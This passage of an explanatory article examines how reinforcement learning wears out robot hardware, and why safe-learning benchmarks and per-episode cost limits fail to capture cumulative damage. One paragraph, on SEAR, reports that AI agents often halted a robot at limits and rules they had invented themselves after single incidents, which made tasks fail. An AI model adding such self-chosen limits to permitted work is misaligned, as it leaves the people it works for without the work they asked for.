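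The team's main remedy was to fit larger motors than the robot needs. By their calculation, a knee has to hold 0.66 newton-metres when the robot stands on two legs, and the motor has a nominal torque of 0.82. The cheaper version of the robot needs 0.54, but its motors are rated at 0.28, so they overheat. When the team stalled the joints under a heavy load, one of the cheap motors reached 72 °C after about half an hour and shut down. The shutdown protects the motor from heat, but not from gradual wear of its plastic teeth. The torque calculation accounts for the robot's weight but not the impact of a foot on the floor.

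Other remedies accept wear and make worn parts cheap to replace. One robot has a 3D-printed torso and legs, with rubbery printed socks to protect its feet, and its other components cost about $2,200 in total. A new leg therefore costs little, and fitting one resets that part's damage to zero, so a lifetime damage budget would apply to each part separately.

The team also shortened the most erratic phase of learning. Their version of SAC normally begins with 5,000 random steps, which take ten minutes. They cut this to 2,000 steps, or four minutes, and the robot learned about as well. The change may reduce wear less than it seems to, since Leo's untrained learner strained its gears even without random actions.

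*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays video games by moving an ordinary joystick. The plastic gears in its motors wore out first, and the team replaced them with metal ones. Then the joystick wore out, although people use the same model for long periods without trouble. The cause was probably the motors' factory settings, which moved the stick too abruptly. The team chose settings that made the motion smoother and added a "reflex", a program that continuously checks the current in each motor and, above 1.2 amperes, stops the movement and releases the torque for a millisecond. After these changes, the robots ran for weeks on the same joystick without significant wear, including about 145 hours of learning experiments in which nobody had to intervene.

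The reflex is a per-step limit that protects a jammed motor. It wouldn't have protected the joystick from jerks that each stayed below the threshold. The wear fell because the team smoothed the motion in the motor controller, without changing how the learner explored.

The clearest record of wear leading up to a failure comes from a soft robot. Chin, Majidi and Gupta (2024), in *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection*, built a rig in which three soft plastic fingers learn to turn a knob. At each step, one finger makes a sweep lasting about five seconds. The rig completed training runs of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 steps. In a fourth run, planned for 131,072 steps, a finger failed at its hinge after 10,714. By then the rig had been active for 7.25 days and 125,402 steps.

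A good attempt at the task took four steps, or about one thirty-thousandth of the hinge's life, so no sensible per-episode limit would have given a warning. A limit on each training run would also have missed the problem, because the finger broke during the shortest of the four runs, after damage had accumulated in the hinge over the first three.

### Noise that depends on the state

Better hardware raises the amount of rough treatment a robot can take. Smoother exploration reduces the rough treatment itself, and the limit on voltage changes in Leo's simulations was an early version of it. That method suits a motor with seven voltage levels. Most newer algorithms choose commands from a continuous range, and they usually explore by adding noise:

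a = μ(s) + ε

Here μ(s) is the policy's command in state s before noise is added, and ε is the noise, a new random number at each step. Suppose μ(s) is 0 at two consecutive steps, to hold a joint still. If the noise is +0.3 at the first step and −0.4 at the next, the motor pushes one way and then immediately the other. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such noise can damage motors and explores poorly, because opposite pushes may cancel out before the robot has moved far.

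Their method, generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE), calculates the noise from the state:

a = μ(s) + θ·z(s)

The features z(s) are the numbers that the policy's neural network computes just before it outputs a command, and θ is a set of random weights that the program draws once and keeps for n steps. A robot's joints move only slightly in one step, so z(s) usually changes only slightly, and so does the noise. For example, if a single feature with a weight of 0.6 goes from 0.50 to 0.52, the noise goes from 0.300 to 0.312. The motor keeps pushing the same way, so the robot can learn the effect of a consistent deviation. After n steps the program draws new weights and tries another deviation. With n = 1 the noise is independent at each step, and with a large n the robot may try too few deviations in a long episode.

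To compare smoothness, Raffin and colleagues define a continuity cost:

C = 100 · E[((aₜ₊₁ − aₜ)/Δ)²]

where Δ is the full range of the command. A constant command scores 0, and one that jumps from one extreme to the other at every step scores 100. The table gives this cost during training for four simulated walking and running tasks, with the return of the finished policy in brackets. All runs used SAC. OU is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise from Leo's simulations.

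| Noise | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 (2,562) | 2.0 (2,600) | 1.8 (1,661) | 1.8 (2,216) |
| Independent | 4.8 (2,994) | 5.1 (3,394) | 3.6 (2,434) | 3.6 (2,225) |
| OU | 2.9 (2,692) | 2.3 (2,849) | 2.1 (2,200) | 2.0 (2,089) |
| gSDE, n = 8 | 4.1 (2,850) | 3.9 (3,459) | 2.4 (2,646) | 2.5 (2,341) |
| gSDE, n = 64 | 3.5 (2,970) | 3.5 (3,160) | 2.0 (2,476) | 2.3 (2,324) |

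With n = 8, gSDE had a 15 to 33% lower continuity cost than independent noise and a higher average return on three of the four tasks. OU noise was smoother still but reduced performance somewhat. A learner without noise (first row) still had 39 to 54% of the continuity cost of one with independent noise, so much of the jerkiness comes from the policy itself, which limits what any of these methods can achieve.

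The continuity cost also only approximates wear. It penalizes a full jump four times as heavily as one half the size, but doubling the stress does about fourteen times the damage on the fatigue curve that Meijdam used for Leo's gears. A few violent jumps could therefore matter more than they appear to in the average.

Raffin and colleagues trained a robot neck that bends when four motors pull on tendons. They kept the force on each tendon between 10 and 40 newtons and let it change by at most 5 newtons per step. Independent noise stayed within both limits, but the team had to stop the experiment early because the rapid changes in force rubbed the tendons against their bearings and would have broken them. With generalized state-dependent exploration (gSDE), the neck trained for two hours and reached average errors below 3 mm and 3 degrees, as did a conventional controller. A four-legged robot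 also learned to walk with gSDE in about eight hours, and a model car learned to drive around a track in under 30 minutes.

In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) report that red noise, which drifts slowly, gave smoother exploration than gSDE in 6,000 simulated training runs with a robot arm and a robot hand. Red noise cut the jerk of the commands to 32% of its level under independent noise, while gSDE cut it to 44%. The robots also learned better with red noise than with gSDE. But López and Cruz drew new gSDE weights only once per episode, and the robots might have learned better with gSDE if the weights had changed more often.

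They have not yet tested red noise on a real robot, and the result may not hold for robots that walk. In their demonstration, red noise alone moved the arm's gripper an average of 61 cm from its starting point, compared with 25 cm for independent noise. An arm bolted to a table can safely move that far, but Leo's many falls under OU noise suggest that a legged robot might not be able to.

### A robot that changes as it learns

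Wear also makes the learning problem harder. Chin and colleagues write the behaviour of a robot as

xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, uₜ, ψₜ)

where x is the state, u the command and ψ stands for everything about the body that affects the result, such as friction or stiffness. The standard theory treats ψ as constant. In a real robot it drifts as material wears or heats up, and it jumps when a part breaks or someone replaces it. It may also follow the temperature of the room through day and night. The same command then has a different effect, and what the robot learned last week describes a body it no longer has.

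The Open Ant changed in this way during its own experiments. The holes altered the structure of its feet, and its walking ground dust off the wooden floor, which changed the grip. SAC learns by replaying stored experience, and the store here held a million time steps. An 80-minute trial fills only 40,000, so data from the first minutes stayed in use until the end. Lupu and colleagues did not measure how much this old data hurt learning. In some runs, performance collapsed for a while for reasons they could not identify. This also happened in simulation, where nothing wears, so wear can't be the whole explanation.

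Javed and colleagues have better evidence that small physical differences matter. They trained policies on one joystick robot for six hours and then moved them to a second robot of identical build. The policies did worse in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. In the two games where the team let the program keep learning on the second robot, its play improved. The experiment compared two robots, though, rather than one robot before and after wear.

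Continued learning is a natural response to wear, but it can hide the damage. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025), researchers used a bolt cutter to buckle or break half of a soft robot's actuators in the middle of training, and the robot learned its balancing task almost as well as it did without the damage. An operator who watched only the reward might not notice the damage. *Physical AI* (2026) says that different kinds of drift need different remedies, and that a loose camera mount calls for repair and recalibration. It recommends recording each intended action and the measured response, which would let an engineer spot a joint that needs more and more effort for the same movement.

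Researchers can also keep wear out of their results by replacing parts. In *Models Matter*, Voigt and Haddadin (2026) had 22 robot arms practise inserting plugs, keys and connectors in 693,000 trials over 68 days. They inspected the parts before and after every run and replaced those whose wear had begun to change the task. When they found damage, they discarded all trials since the last good inspection and repeated them. This is sound experimental practice, and it works because a person can see a worn plug. But the published success rates therefore describe learning with parts in good condition, which a robot in a factory won't always have.

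### What simulation removes

Many researchers avoid most of this by training in simulation, where a fall breaks nothing. *Robotic World Model* (2025) reports that a simulated robot failed more than 20 times on average during online learning, and gives this as one reason for not training on the real machine. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a program that trained for 10 million simulated steps and then drove a real model car at 20 steps per second. It drove jerkily and crashed at first, but its driving became stable after about 10,000 more steps, or eight minutes. At the same speed, the simulated practice would have taken nearly six days on the real car.

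That is a large reduction, and it falls in the clumsy early phase that was so hard on Leo. But someone still has to test the simulated policies on a real robot to find out which ones work. Lupu and colleagues tried ten on the real Open Ant, for ten minutes each. All ten made the robot walk in the right direction, but the policy that did best in simulation ranked only sixth on the robot.

A simulated learner can also pick up habits that would stress a real machine. In early experiments, the simulated Open Ant earned high rewards by rapidly jittering its feet, which moved it forward only because the simulation modeled contact with the floor inaccurately. The team corrected the contact settings. Such a correction would not eliminate a gait that moves the real robot forward but strains its gears, because an ordinary simulator doesn't model gear wear.

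Correcting a simulator requires measurements from real robots, and collecting them also causes damage. *ASAP* (2025) recorded agile movements of real humanoid robots to make its simulator more accurate. The motors overheated, and two Unitree G1 humanoids were "broken to some extent". For some tasks, even a corrected simulator may not be good enough. Voigt and Haddadin argue that simulators cannot yet capture the friction and deformation in a tight plug, and they trained only on real arms, where general-purpose algorithms repeatedly destroyed components. Their method, which has the stages of an insertion built in and adjusts just 33 numbers, needed 160 trials per run instead of 500. Learning from fewer trials is another way to protect the hardware when simulation fails.

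The newest systems still practise on real robots. In *SEAR* (2026), AI agents including Fable, Opus and GPT-6 Astra wore through a two-armed robot's gripper pads while practising tasks. They were cautious about other things. In 87 of 116 failed or partly failed tests, the robot stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen itself, typically after a single incident in practice. Pads thin a little with every grasp, so there is no incident to learn from until they are nearly gone.

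Simulation helps least once a robot is in use, because its body keeps changing and it may have to keep learning. The model car needed only eight minutes of rough driving to adapt, which a limit on each adaptation could easily allow. But a car that adapts again after every worn tyre or new motor repeats that driving many times on the same gearbox, and the wear accumulates.

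## What the standard safe-learning benchmark counts

Whether researchers notice cumulative wear depends partly on the tests they use to compare learning algorithms. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, as one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. One of Safety Gym's three measures covers all of training, so it could in principle reveal slow damage, but none of the benchmark's costs represents wear, and its cost limit applies to one episode.

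### Hazards, vases and a limit of 25

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safe exploration, and introduced Safety Gym to measure progress on it. In Safety Gym, a robot moves around a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a goal. The robot is either Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs.

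In the simplest task with a constraint, Point earns reward for approaching a goal circle on the floor and a bonus for reaching it, after which the goal moves elsewhere. Other circles scattered around the floor are hazards, which the robot should not enter. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. In other tasks, there is a cost for touching fragile vases, bumping into pillars, pressing a wrong button or hitting moving objects called "gremlins". A step with several of these mistakes still has a cost of 1.

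An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and its cost may not exceed 25 on average, so Point may spend up to 2.5% of its time in hazards. After each episode, the program rearranges the layout, sets upright any vases the robot knocked over, and resets the cost to zero.

Ray and colleagues report the average return per episode, the average cost per episode and the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of training steps. A limit of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. They compared several constrained algorithms with PPO, a common algorithm that ignores costs. Two of them, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, adjust a penalty λ during training. By the end, their cost above the limit was 2 to 3% of PPO's, averaged over 18 tasks. Their cost rates were about a quarter of PPO's, but they earned only 24% and 33% of its return. Constrained Policy Optimization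 (CPO), which recalculates its penalty at every update, kept 78% of PPO's return but had 59% of its excess cost.

### Which harms have a cost

All of these costs depend on where the robot is or what it touches. A robot that abruptly reverses its motors over and over on clear floor incurs none. Ray and colleagues come closest to addressing wear when they suggest that future benchmarks might scale a robot's commands by a physical quantity such as energy.

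Its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), covers more kinds of harm and adds robots, tasks and a library of 16 algorithms. In the new velocity tasks, a robot gets more reward for moving faster, but the benchmark penalises excessive speed. In other tasks, two robotic hands throw and catch a ball. One joint of a forefinger can turn 20 degrees either way, and the benchmark gives a penalty of 1 for each step the joint is more than 10 degrees from the centre.

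An engineer might set limits like these to protect a machine, since slower and smaller movements usually mean lighter loads. However, a finger that swings between −9 and +9 degrees incurs no penalty, even if it does so a million times. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark omits some forms of constraint, but the example they give is the safety of people who work with robots.

The *GUARD* benchmark (2023) builds directly on Safety Gym. Another benchmark, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), lets researchers disturb a simulated robot's commands, sensor readings and inertia. This could help to test a controller on a body that has changed, but the researcher causes the change, whereas real wear results from the robot's own movements.

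The best-known safe-learning benchmark and its main successor therefore both leave out wear, though two benchmarks are too few to show that the whole field has neglected it. The omission would not be hard to fix. Both benchmarks let users define their own cost functions, and a program could estimate gear damage from the simulated torques. The program would also have to keep the damage total when it resets everything else.

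### What a cost rate hides

Ray and colleagues admit that their choice of cost rate is debatable. They prefer it to measures that count only the cost above the limit, because a given amount of cost usually means the same amount of risk whether it falls above or below the limit. This reasoning suits wear well. Multiplying the rate by the number of steps also gives the total cost accumulated in training, which is the quantity a lifetime budget limits.

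Comparing rates can be misleading, though. A learner with a cost rate of 0.05 that needs a million steps has a total cost of 50,000. A learner with a rate of 0.02 that needs ten million steps has a total of 200,000, so it does four times as much damage despite its lower rate. Ray and colleagues concede that a much longer run could "average away" a bad start. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), also treats safety as a rate. In its example, the designer of a self-driving car picks an acceptable rate of collisions, and training raises the penalty for a collision until the car meets that rate. A car that drives ten times as far at the same rate has ten times as many collisions.

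Safety-Gymnasium's main tables give only the trained policy's return and cost per episode. They omit the cost rate, so a reader cannot work out from them how much harm the training did.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to the cost rate for a different reason. They argue that a long stay in a forbidden area is worse than a few brief visits with the same total cost. Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), divides the longest unbroken run of costly steps in each episode by the episode's length. In a 50-step episode, a longest run of eight costly steps scores 0.16 and a longest run of three scores 0.06, even if the total cost is the same. The program keeps the highest score in each batch of episodes and averages these scores separately over the beginning, middle and end of training. In their experiments,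 Eckel and colleagues averaged only the worst tenth of the batches.

They tested it on a simple task in which the reward rises towards the centre of a forbidden circle. At the hardest level, CPO and an algorithm called WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC made much longer incursions. CPO's better result is more convincing because its batches contained ten episodes and WCSAC's only one, which gave CPO more chances of a bad score.

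The final policies were a poor guide to this difference. WCSAC's had a cost of almost zero per episode, while CPO's had a cost of 8.3, above the limit of 5. A low EMCC can also be misleading. On three of the four levels, TRPO-Lagrangian had a low EMCC late in training because it had settled on a short path straight through the forbidden circle, even though that path broke the cost limit in every episode.

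EMCC suits harms that build up during exposure and fade afterwards, as heat does in a motor. It does not suit fatigue, because a single safe step ends a run of unsafe steps while the damage remains. A robot that alternates between unsafe and safe steps never has an unsafe run longer than one step, and if the unsafe steps are hard pushes, alternating adds load cycles.

### How much harm the limit allows

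In Safety Gym, the Point and Car robots train for ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes. A learner that incurs a cost of exactly 25 in every episode stays within the per-episode limit but accumulates a total cost of 250,000. Doggo trains for 100 million steps, so it can accumulate 2.5 million under the same limit.

Suppose each unit were a little gear damage and the gear could take B = 10,000 units. Over N = 10,000 episodes, the limit would have to be B/N = 1 unit per episode. If learning took 20,000 episodes instead, a learner that used its full allowance in every episode would break the gear halfway through.

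Allowing equal damage in every episode also works poorly for learning, because a beginner does more damage than an expert. Suppose a learner does 20 units of damage in each of its first 300 episodes and 0.2 in each of the other 9,700. Its total is 6,000 + 1,940 = 7,940, so the gear survives. But it exceeds the per-episode limit of 1 in each of the first 300, so enforcing the limit would stop it from learning.

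In practice, agents often exceed even the limit of 25 for a long time during training. Eckel and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop without going too fast. CPO finished with a cost of 18.7 per episode, which is within the limit. But its cost rate over all ten million training steps was 0.12 per step, for a total of about 1.2 million. That is almost five times what the limit would allow over full-length episodes.

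The rules may have allowed part of that excess. The hopper's episodes can end early, and an episode of 100 steps has the same allowance of 25 as one of 1,000. Leo's episodes also ended when it fell. A per-episode limit therefore gives a robot that falls often a larger allowance per step than one that walks well.

Some algorithms exceed the limit even after training. In Ji and colleagues' results for 20 of the easier navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's trained policy exceeded it on six and CPO's on twelve.

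### Averages, discounts and missing history

The limit also applies only on average. Chance differences between episodes mostly even out over thousands of them, but chance can also affect a whole training run, for instance if a robot happens to pick up a rough gait early on. In the simulations of Leo, the method that limited voltage changes most strictly used up 1.86 gears on average. The confidence interval of ±1.11 over 50 runs implies a standard deviation of about 4 gears, so some runs must have been far worse than the average. An owner with only one robot therefore needs a limit on that robot's total wear.

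Discounting also makes damage count for less the later it occurs in an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 500 has a weight of only 0.0066. If a robot incurred a cost of 1 at every step in the second half of a 1,000-step episode, its total cost would be 500, but its discounted total would be 0.65, far below a limit of 25. Ray and colleagues avoid this by adding up costs without a discount. Ji and colleagues define the constraint with discounted costs and use 0.99 in their algorithms, although the episode costs in their tables, some above 900, are evidently undiscounted sums.

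Another difficulty is that the cost in a CMDP can depend only on the current state and action. This is enough for a hazard, since the robot's position shows whether it is inside. But the blow to one of Leo's gears depends on whether the torque has just changed direction, so the state must include the previous torque for the cost to reflect the blow. For rainflow counting, the state would have to include the turning points of every unfinished load cycle, because a large cycle may begin long before it closes.

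### Safe in every episode

Some newer methods respect the limit from the first training episode. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy, obtained from a simulator or from recorded data, that they assume to be safe. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a learning policy propose each action and accepts the proposal only if

Cₜ + γᵗ·Q(sₜ, aₜ) < d

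Here Cₜ is the discounted cost of the episode so far. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes this action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit d, the cautious policy acts instead. As the program gathers data, its estimates become less pessimistic and it accepts more proposals.

Under the paper's assumptions, SOOPER keeps the expected discounted cost at or below d in every training episode with high probability. Wendl and colleagues trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car stayed within its limit throughout and earned roughly twice as much reward as the cautious policy.

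This closes the gap between training and the finished policy. But over N episodes the guarantee allows a total of N·d, and the undiscounted total could be higher. SOOPER already keeps a running count, Cₜ, and stops taking risks when it gets too high. However, Cₜ returns to zero at the start of each episode, so the robot gets a full allowance no matter how worn it is. Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets as an important unsolved problem.

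### Whether careful episodes should make up for costly ones

Theorists often study algorithms that break the limit while they learn, and they try to prove that the violations stay small over all K episodes. If Jₖ is the expected cost of episode k, they add up the violations in one of two ways:

signed total = Σₖ (Jₖ − d)

positive total = Σₖ max(Jₖ − d, 0)

In the signed total, an episode below the limit offsets one above it. The positive total counts only episodes above the limit, so nothing can offset a violation. The signed total is also called weak regret or "cancel" violation, and the positive total is called strong regret or "hard" violation. Regret here means the accumulated shortfall from what the learner should have done.

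The table gives the results for five imaginary learners with a limit of 25.

| Learner | Cost of each episode | Total cost | Signed total | Positive total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating | 0, 50, 0, 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Improving | 60, 25, 10, 5 | 100 | 0 | 35 |
| Cautious | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | −20 | 0 |
| Steady for longer | 25 in each of eight episodes | 200 | 0 | 0 |

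In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues object to offsetting because an algorithm could break the limit in every second episode and still have a signed total of zero. If a vehicle hits a wall, they point out, overly safe driving in the next episode doesn't help. In practice, algorithms that adjust a penalty λ do tend to swing between too much caution and too little. Ji and colleagues saw these swings in Safety-Gymnasium, where PPO-Lagrangian had more episodes than CPO at both extremes, strongly unsafe and strongly safe. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues had already written in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that they do not consider offsetting safe in practical applications.

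Researchers have since proved much stronger results without it. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm whose positive total grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, keep the positive total almost constant however long training lasts. Their algorithm uses a stricter limit than the real one and gradually relaxes it as the learner gains experience.

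The caution reduces reward. Over K episodes, the method's bound on lost reward grows as K to the power 5/6, compared with the square root of K for the best rival methods. Ignoring constants, the bounds for 10,000 episodes are about 2,150 and 100.

Zuo and colleagues argue that offsetting is wrong for the mechanical and thermal stress that accumulates in a power grid, because such harm cannot be "averaged out". For wear that adds up linearly, this is mistaken. The total cost of training is

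Σₖ Jₖ = K·d + signed total

so with d = B/K, training stays within the lifetime budget B exactly when the signed total is zero or less. The steady, alternating and improving learners in the table wear out a gear equally. Judged by the positive total, the improving learner does worse than the steady one, although the gear has lost the same amount of life and the improving learner has ended up with a far gentler policy.

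Offsetting doesn't require wear to be reversed. Wear never decreases, so if the final total is within B, the gear was within B at every earlier moment too. A learner that causes heavy wear at first risks exceeding B only if it doesn't reduce the wear soon enough. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that the positive total is never lower than the signed one. A bound on the positive total therefore also protects the gear, but it forbids some training that would have been harmless.

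Zuo and colleagues are right when harm rises faster than the cost that represents it. If the cost measures load, an episode below the limit saves much less life than an episode equally far above it uses up, because doubling the stress on a gear like Leo's does about fourteen times the damage. The better remedy there is to make the cost measure estimated damage instead. Offsetting also fails for harms that begin only above a threshold. If a motor overheats enough to ruin its insulation, having run cool earlier does not undo the damage. Fatigue is not perfectly linear either. Parts tend to break sooner than Miner's rule predicts when hard loads come before gentle ones, so a budget that allows heavy loads early needs a safety margin.

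For a lifetime budget, neither sum is enough by itself. The learner that stays at the limit for eight episodes does twice as much damage as the one that stops after four, but each scores zero on both sums.

### Treating all of training as one episode

Defenders of the CMDP can correctly reply that these are faults in how researchers use it. Ray and colleagues argue that well-designed cost functions can express a vast range of constraints. If all of training counts as a single episode, the limit becomes a lifetime budget for any harm that adds up, provided the state contains the history needed to calculate that harm. But the learner loses a good deal under this setup.

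Most theoretical guarantees lose their meaning, because they rely on many episodes. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), the main term of the bound on lost reward is

√(S·A·H³·K)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and K the number of episodes. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the most a learner can lose over K episodes is H·K. The bound says something useful only if it is lower than that, which requires K to be greater than S·A·H. With a single episode, K = 1, and the bound exceeds the worst possible result. This doesn't prove that a robot can't learn in one long episode, only that the theorem no longer promises that it will.

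Practical algorithms that adjust a penalty λ have a similar problem, because they correct it only after some episodes have finished. If training is a single episode, the correction comes too late. An algorithm could update λ during the episode, but it would need to predict how much damage the rest of training will do.

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) explains that in tasks with a budget, including Safety Gym, a policy should observe both the remaining budget and the remaining time. A risky shortcut may make sense with 20 units left but not with 1. In ordinary training, the budget resets every episode, so the robot can practise each situation thousands of times. In a single lifelong episode, the budget only goes down and the robot passes each level once, so it has no experience of the most important situation, an almost empty budget, when it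 reaches it.

Sun and colleagues simplify the problem by ending an episode at the first safety violation, however small. They report that this works well on most standard benchmarks, since a robot can usually complete the task without entering a hazard, but that a learner that keeps getting stopped sees only a small part of its surroundings. Their shortcut can't be used for wear, because every movement does some damage and the first step would end the training. Constant wear also limits the use of a cautious backup policy. Once a robot has used up its lifetime wear budget, even careful walking exceeds it, and the only safe action is to stop.

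Wear also undermines one argument for using a constraint. Ray and colleagues prefer a constraint to a trade-off between goals because, in their view, safety requirements usually have a point beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. For example, a robot that already avoids every hazard gains nothing by keeping farther away. A gear has no such point unless its loads are below an endurance limit. It has more life left at D = 0.5 than at D = 0.9, but a budget of 1 allows both and gives the learner no reason to prefer the first. A designer who wants the gear to last must also reward the robot for reducing wear.

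## A robot taught to spare its tools

A reward for reducing wear is difficult to calculate because a robot usually has no sensor for fatigue. Wu and colleagues devised such a reward for a robot arm that uses simple tools. They had in mind work on the Moon, in ruins or in mines, where a robot can't carry a special tool for every job or easily replace a broken one.

The arm learned to push a 2 kg cylinder across a carpet to a target. In a second task, it pressed down a door handle and pulled the door open by 30 degrees. The researchers designed four tools with thick and thin parts, so a tool's life depended on which part the robot pushed or pulled with. A learner rewarded only for completing the task tends to pick the easiest contact, even on a thin part.

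### From forces to remaining life

Training took place in a simulator, which records the forces on the tool. After each episode, finite element analysis divides the tool into a mesh of small elements and calculates how the stress in each one changed over time. Rainflow counting sorts each stress history into load cycles. Miner's rule then gives each element i a damage fraction Dᵢ. The element's remaining useful life is

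ηᵢ = 1/Dᵢ − 1

If an episode uses a thousandth of an element's life, Dᵢ is 0.001 and the element could survive 999 more episodes like it. The tool's remaining life η is the smallest ηᵢ, since one broken element can ruin the whole tool.

### Sorting an irregular load into cycles

Suppose the stress in an element goes 0, 5, 2, 4, 0, in arbitrary units. It rises to 5 and returns to 0, which makes one cycle with a range of 5. On the way down it rises from 2 to 4 and falls back, which makes a second cycle with a range of 2.

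Shi, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms in Pay for Performance Settings*, describe how a program finds such cycles. It takes four turning points in a row and compares the three movements between them. If the middle movement is no larger than either of the others, the program counts it as a full cycle and deletes its two end points. Here the points 5, 2, 4 and 0 give movements of 3, 2 and 4, so the program counts a cycle of range 2 and deletes the 2 and the 4. That leaves the large cycle of 0, 5, 0.

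If damage grows with the fifth power of the range, the large cycle does 5⁵ = 3,125 units of damage and the small one 2⁵ = 32, or 3,157 in total. A simpler program might treat each movement as half a cycle of its own:

| Movement | Damage as a separate half-cycle | Damage given the earlier loads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1,562.5 | 1,562.5 |
| 5 to 2 | 121.5 | 121.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 to 0 | 512 | 1,457 |
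| Total | 2,212 | 3,157 |

The simple count is 30% too low, and the whole error comes from the last movement. That movement is a fall of 4 units by itself, but it also completes the fall from 5 to 0 that the small rise interrupted. It does 16 units of damage by closing the small cycle and (5⁵ − 3⁵)/2 = 1,441 units of damage by extending the larger fall from 3 units to 5.

The damage from a step therefore depends on the loads before and after it. A rise from 2 to 4 does 16 units of damage if the stress has just turned at 2, but (4⁵ − 2⁵)/2 = 496 if the stress has been rising from 0. For a fall from 5 to 2, if the stress had afterwards gone back up to 5 and stayed there, the fall would have belonged to a cycle of range 3 instead of range 5. A per-step cost that depends only on the current stress and the next movement misses these differences.

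Batteries pose the same problem because their aging depends on how deeply each cycle discharges them. Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a seemingly harmless action may contribute to a deep cycle later. Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, add the last three turning points to the state so that the program can penalize each step that deepens the current cycle.

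They state that three points are enough. That is true of the example above, but not when the swings keep shrinking. After 0, 10, 1, 9, 2, a rise to 12 completes two cycles, between 9 and 2 and between 10 and 1. A program that has kept only 1, 9 and 2 will miss the second cycle.

### A reward at the end of the episode

Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by waiting until the episode is over and the whole stress history is available. The robot then receives a life reward:

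R_life = (η − η_low)/(η_high − η_low)

The bounds η_low and η_high mark a short and a long tool life. The life reward is zero if the robot has not completed the task. Without this rule, the robot could earn a high reward by leaving the cylinder alone, since an unused tool doesn't wear.

A pushing episode has 20 steps, and a reward that comes only at the last one gives the learner little help in recognising a bad contact near the beginning. The program therefore adds part of the life reward to every step:

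rₜ = r_task + 0.95^(T−t) · R_life

where T is the last step. The last step gets the full life reward, and a step ten steps earlier gets 60% of it. These shares depend only on timing, so a step that did most of the damage gets no less than the harmless step before it. The learner has to discover which contacts are bad from the differences between many episodes.

Nobody knows beforehand what counts as a long life for a particular tool and task, so the program adjusts the bounds as it learns. It finds the 5th and 95th percentiles of tool life in the last 500 successful episodes, and after each episode it moves the bounds a fifth of the way towards them. With bounds of 100 and 600, for example, a life of 350 earns a reward of 0.5. Once the robot has improved and the bounds have risen to 300 and 1,300, the same life earns only 0.05. The program also recalculates the rewards of stored episodes,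 so the rewards for old successes shrink as the bounds rise.

The researchers compared the adaptive reward with a fixed reward of 1 − 1/η. Doubling a tool's life from 500 to 1,000 raises the fixed reward only from 0.998 to 0.999, which barely rewards the improvement. Tool life increased little during training with the fixed reward, and the adaptive reward did better on all four tools.

### Longer-lived tools

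In 100 simulated trials per tool, the tools lasted 1.33 to 8.01 times as long under the new policies as under policies trained only to complete the pushing task. (The article's introduction gives a maximum of 12.54, which does not match its results.) The cylinder ended about as close to the target under both sets of policies.

Two of the tools were also tried on the simulated door. They lasted 4.61 and 6.49 times as long under the new policy as under the task-only policy, and both kinds of policy opened the door every time. With the first tool, the task-only policy twisted the tool and hooked the handle with a weak part, while the new policy pressed straight down with a stronger part.

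Wu and colleagues then printed these two tools in plastic and had a real robot repeat each task until the tool broke. They cut small notches into the tools to make them fail sooner. The table shows the average number of successful uses over three trials. "Over" means the researchers stopped the tests before the tools broke.

| Task | Tool | Task reward only | With life reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 1 | 844 | 1,682 |
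| Pushing | 2 | 281 | over 900 |
| Door | 1 | 611 | over 1,900 |
| Door | 2 | 522 | 824 |

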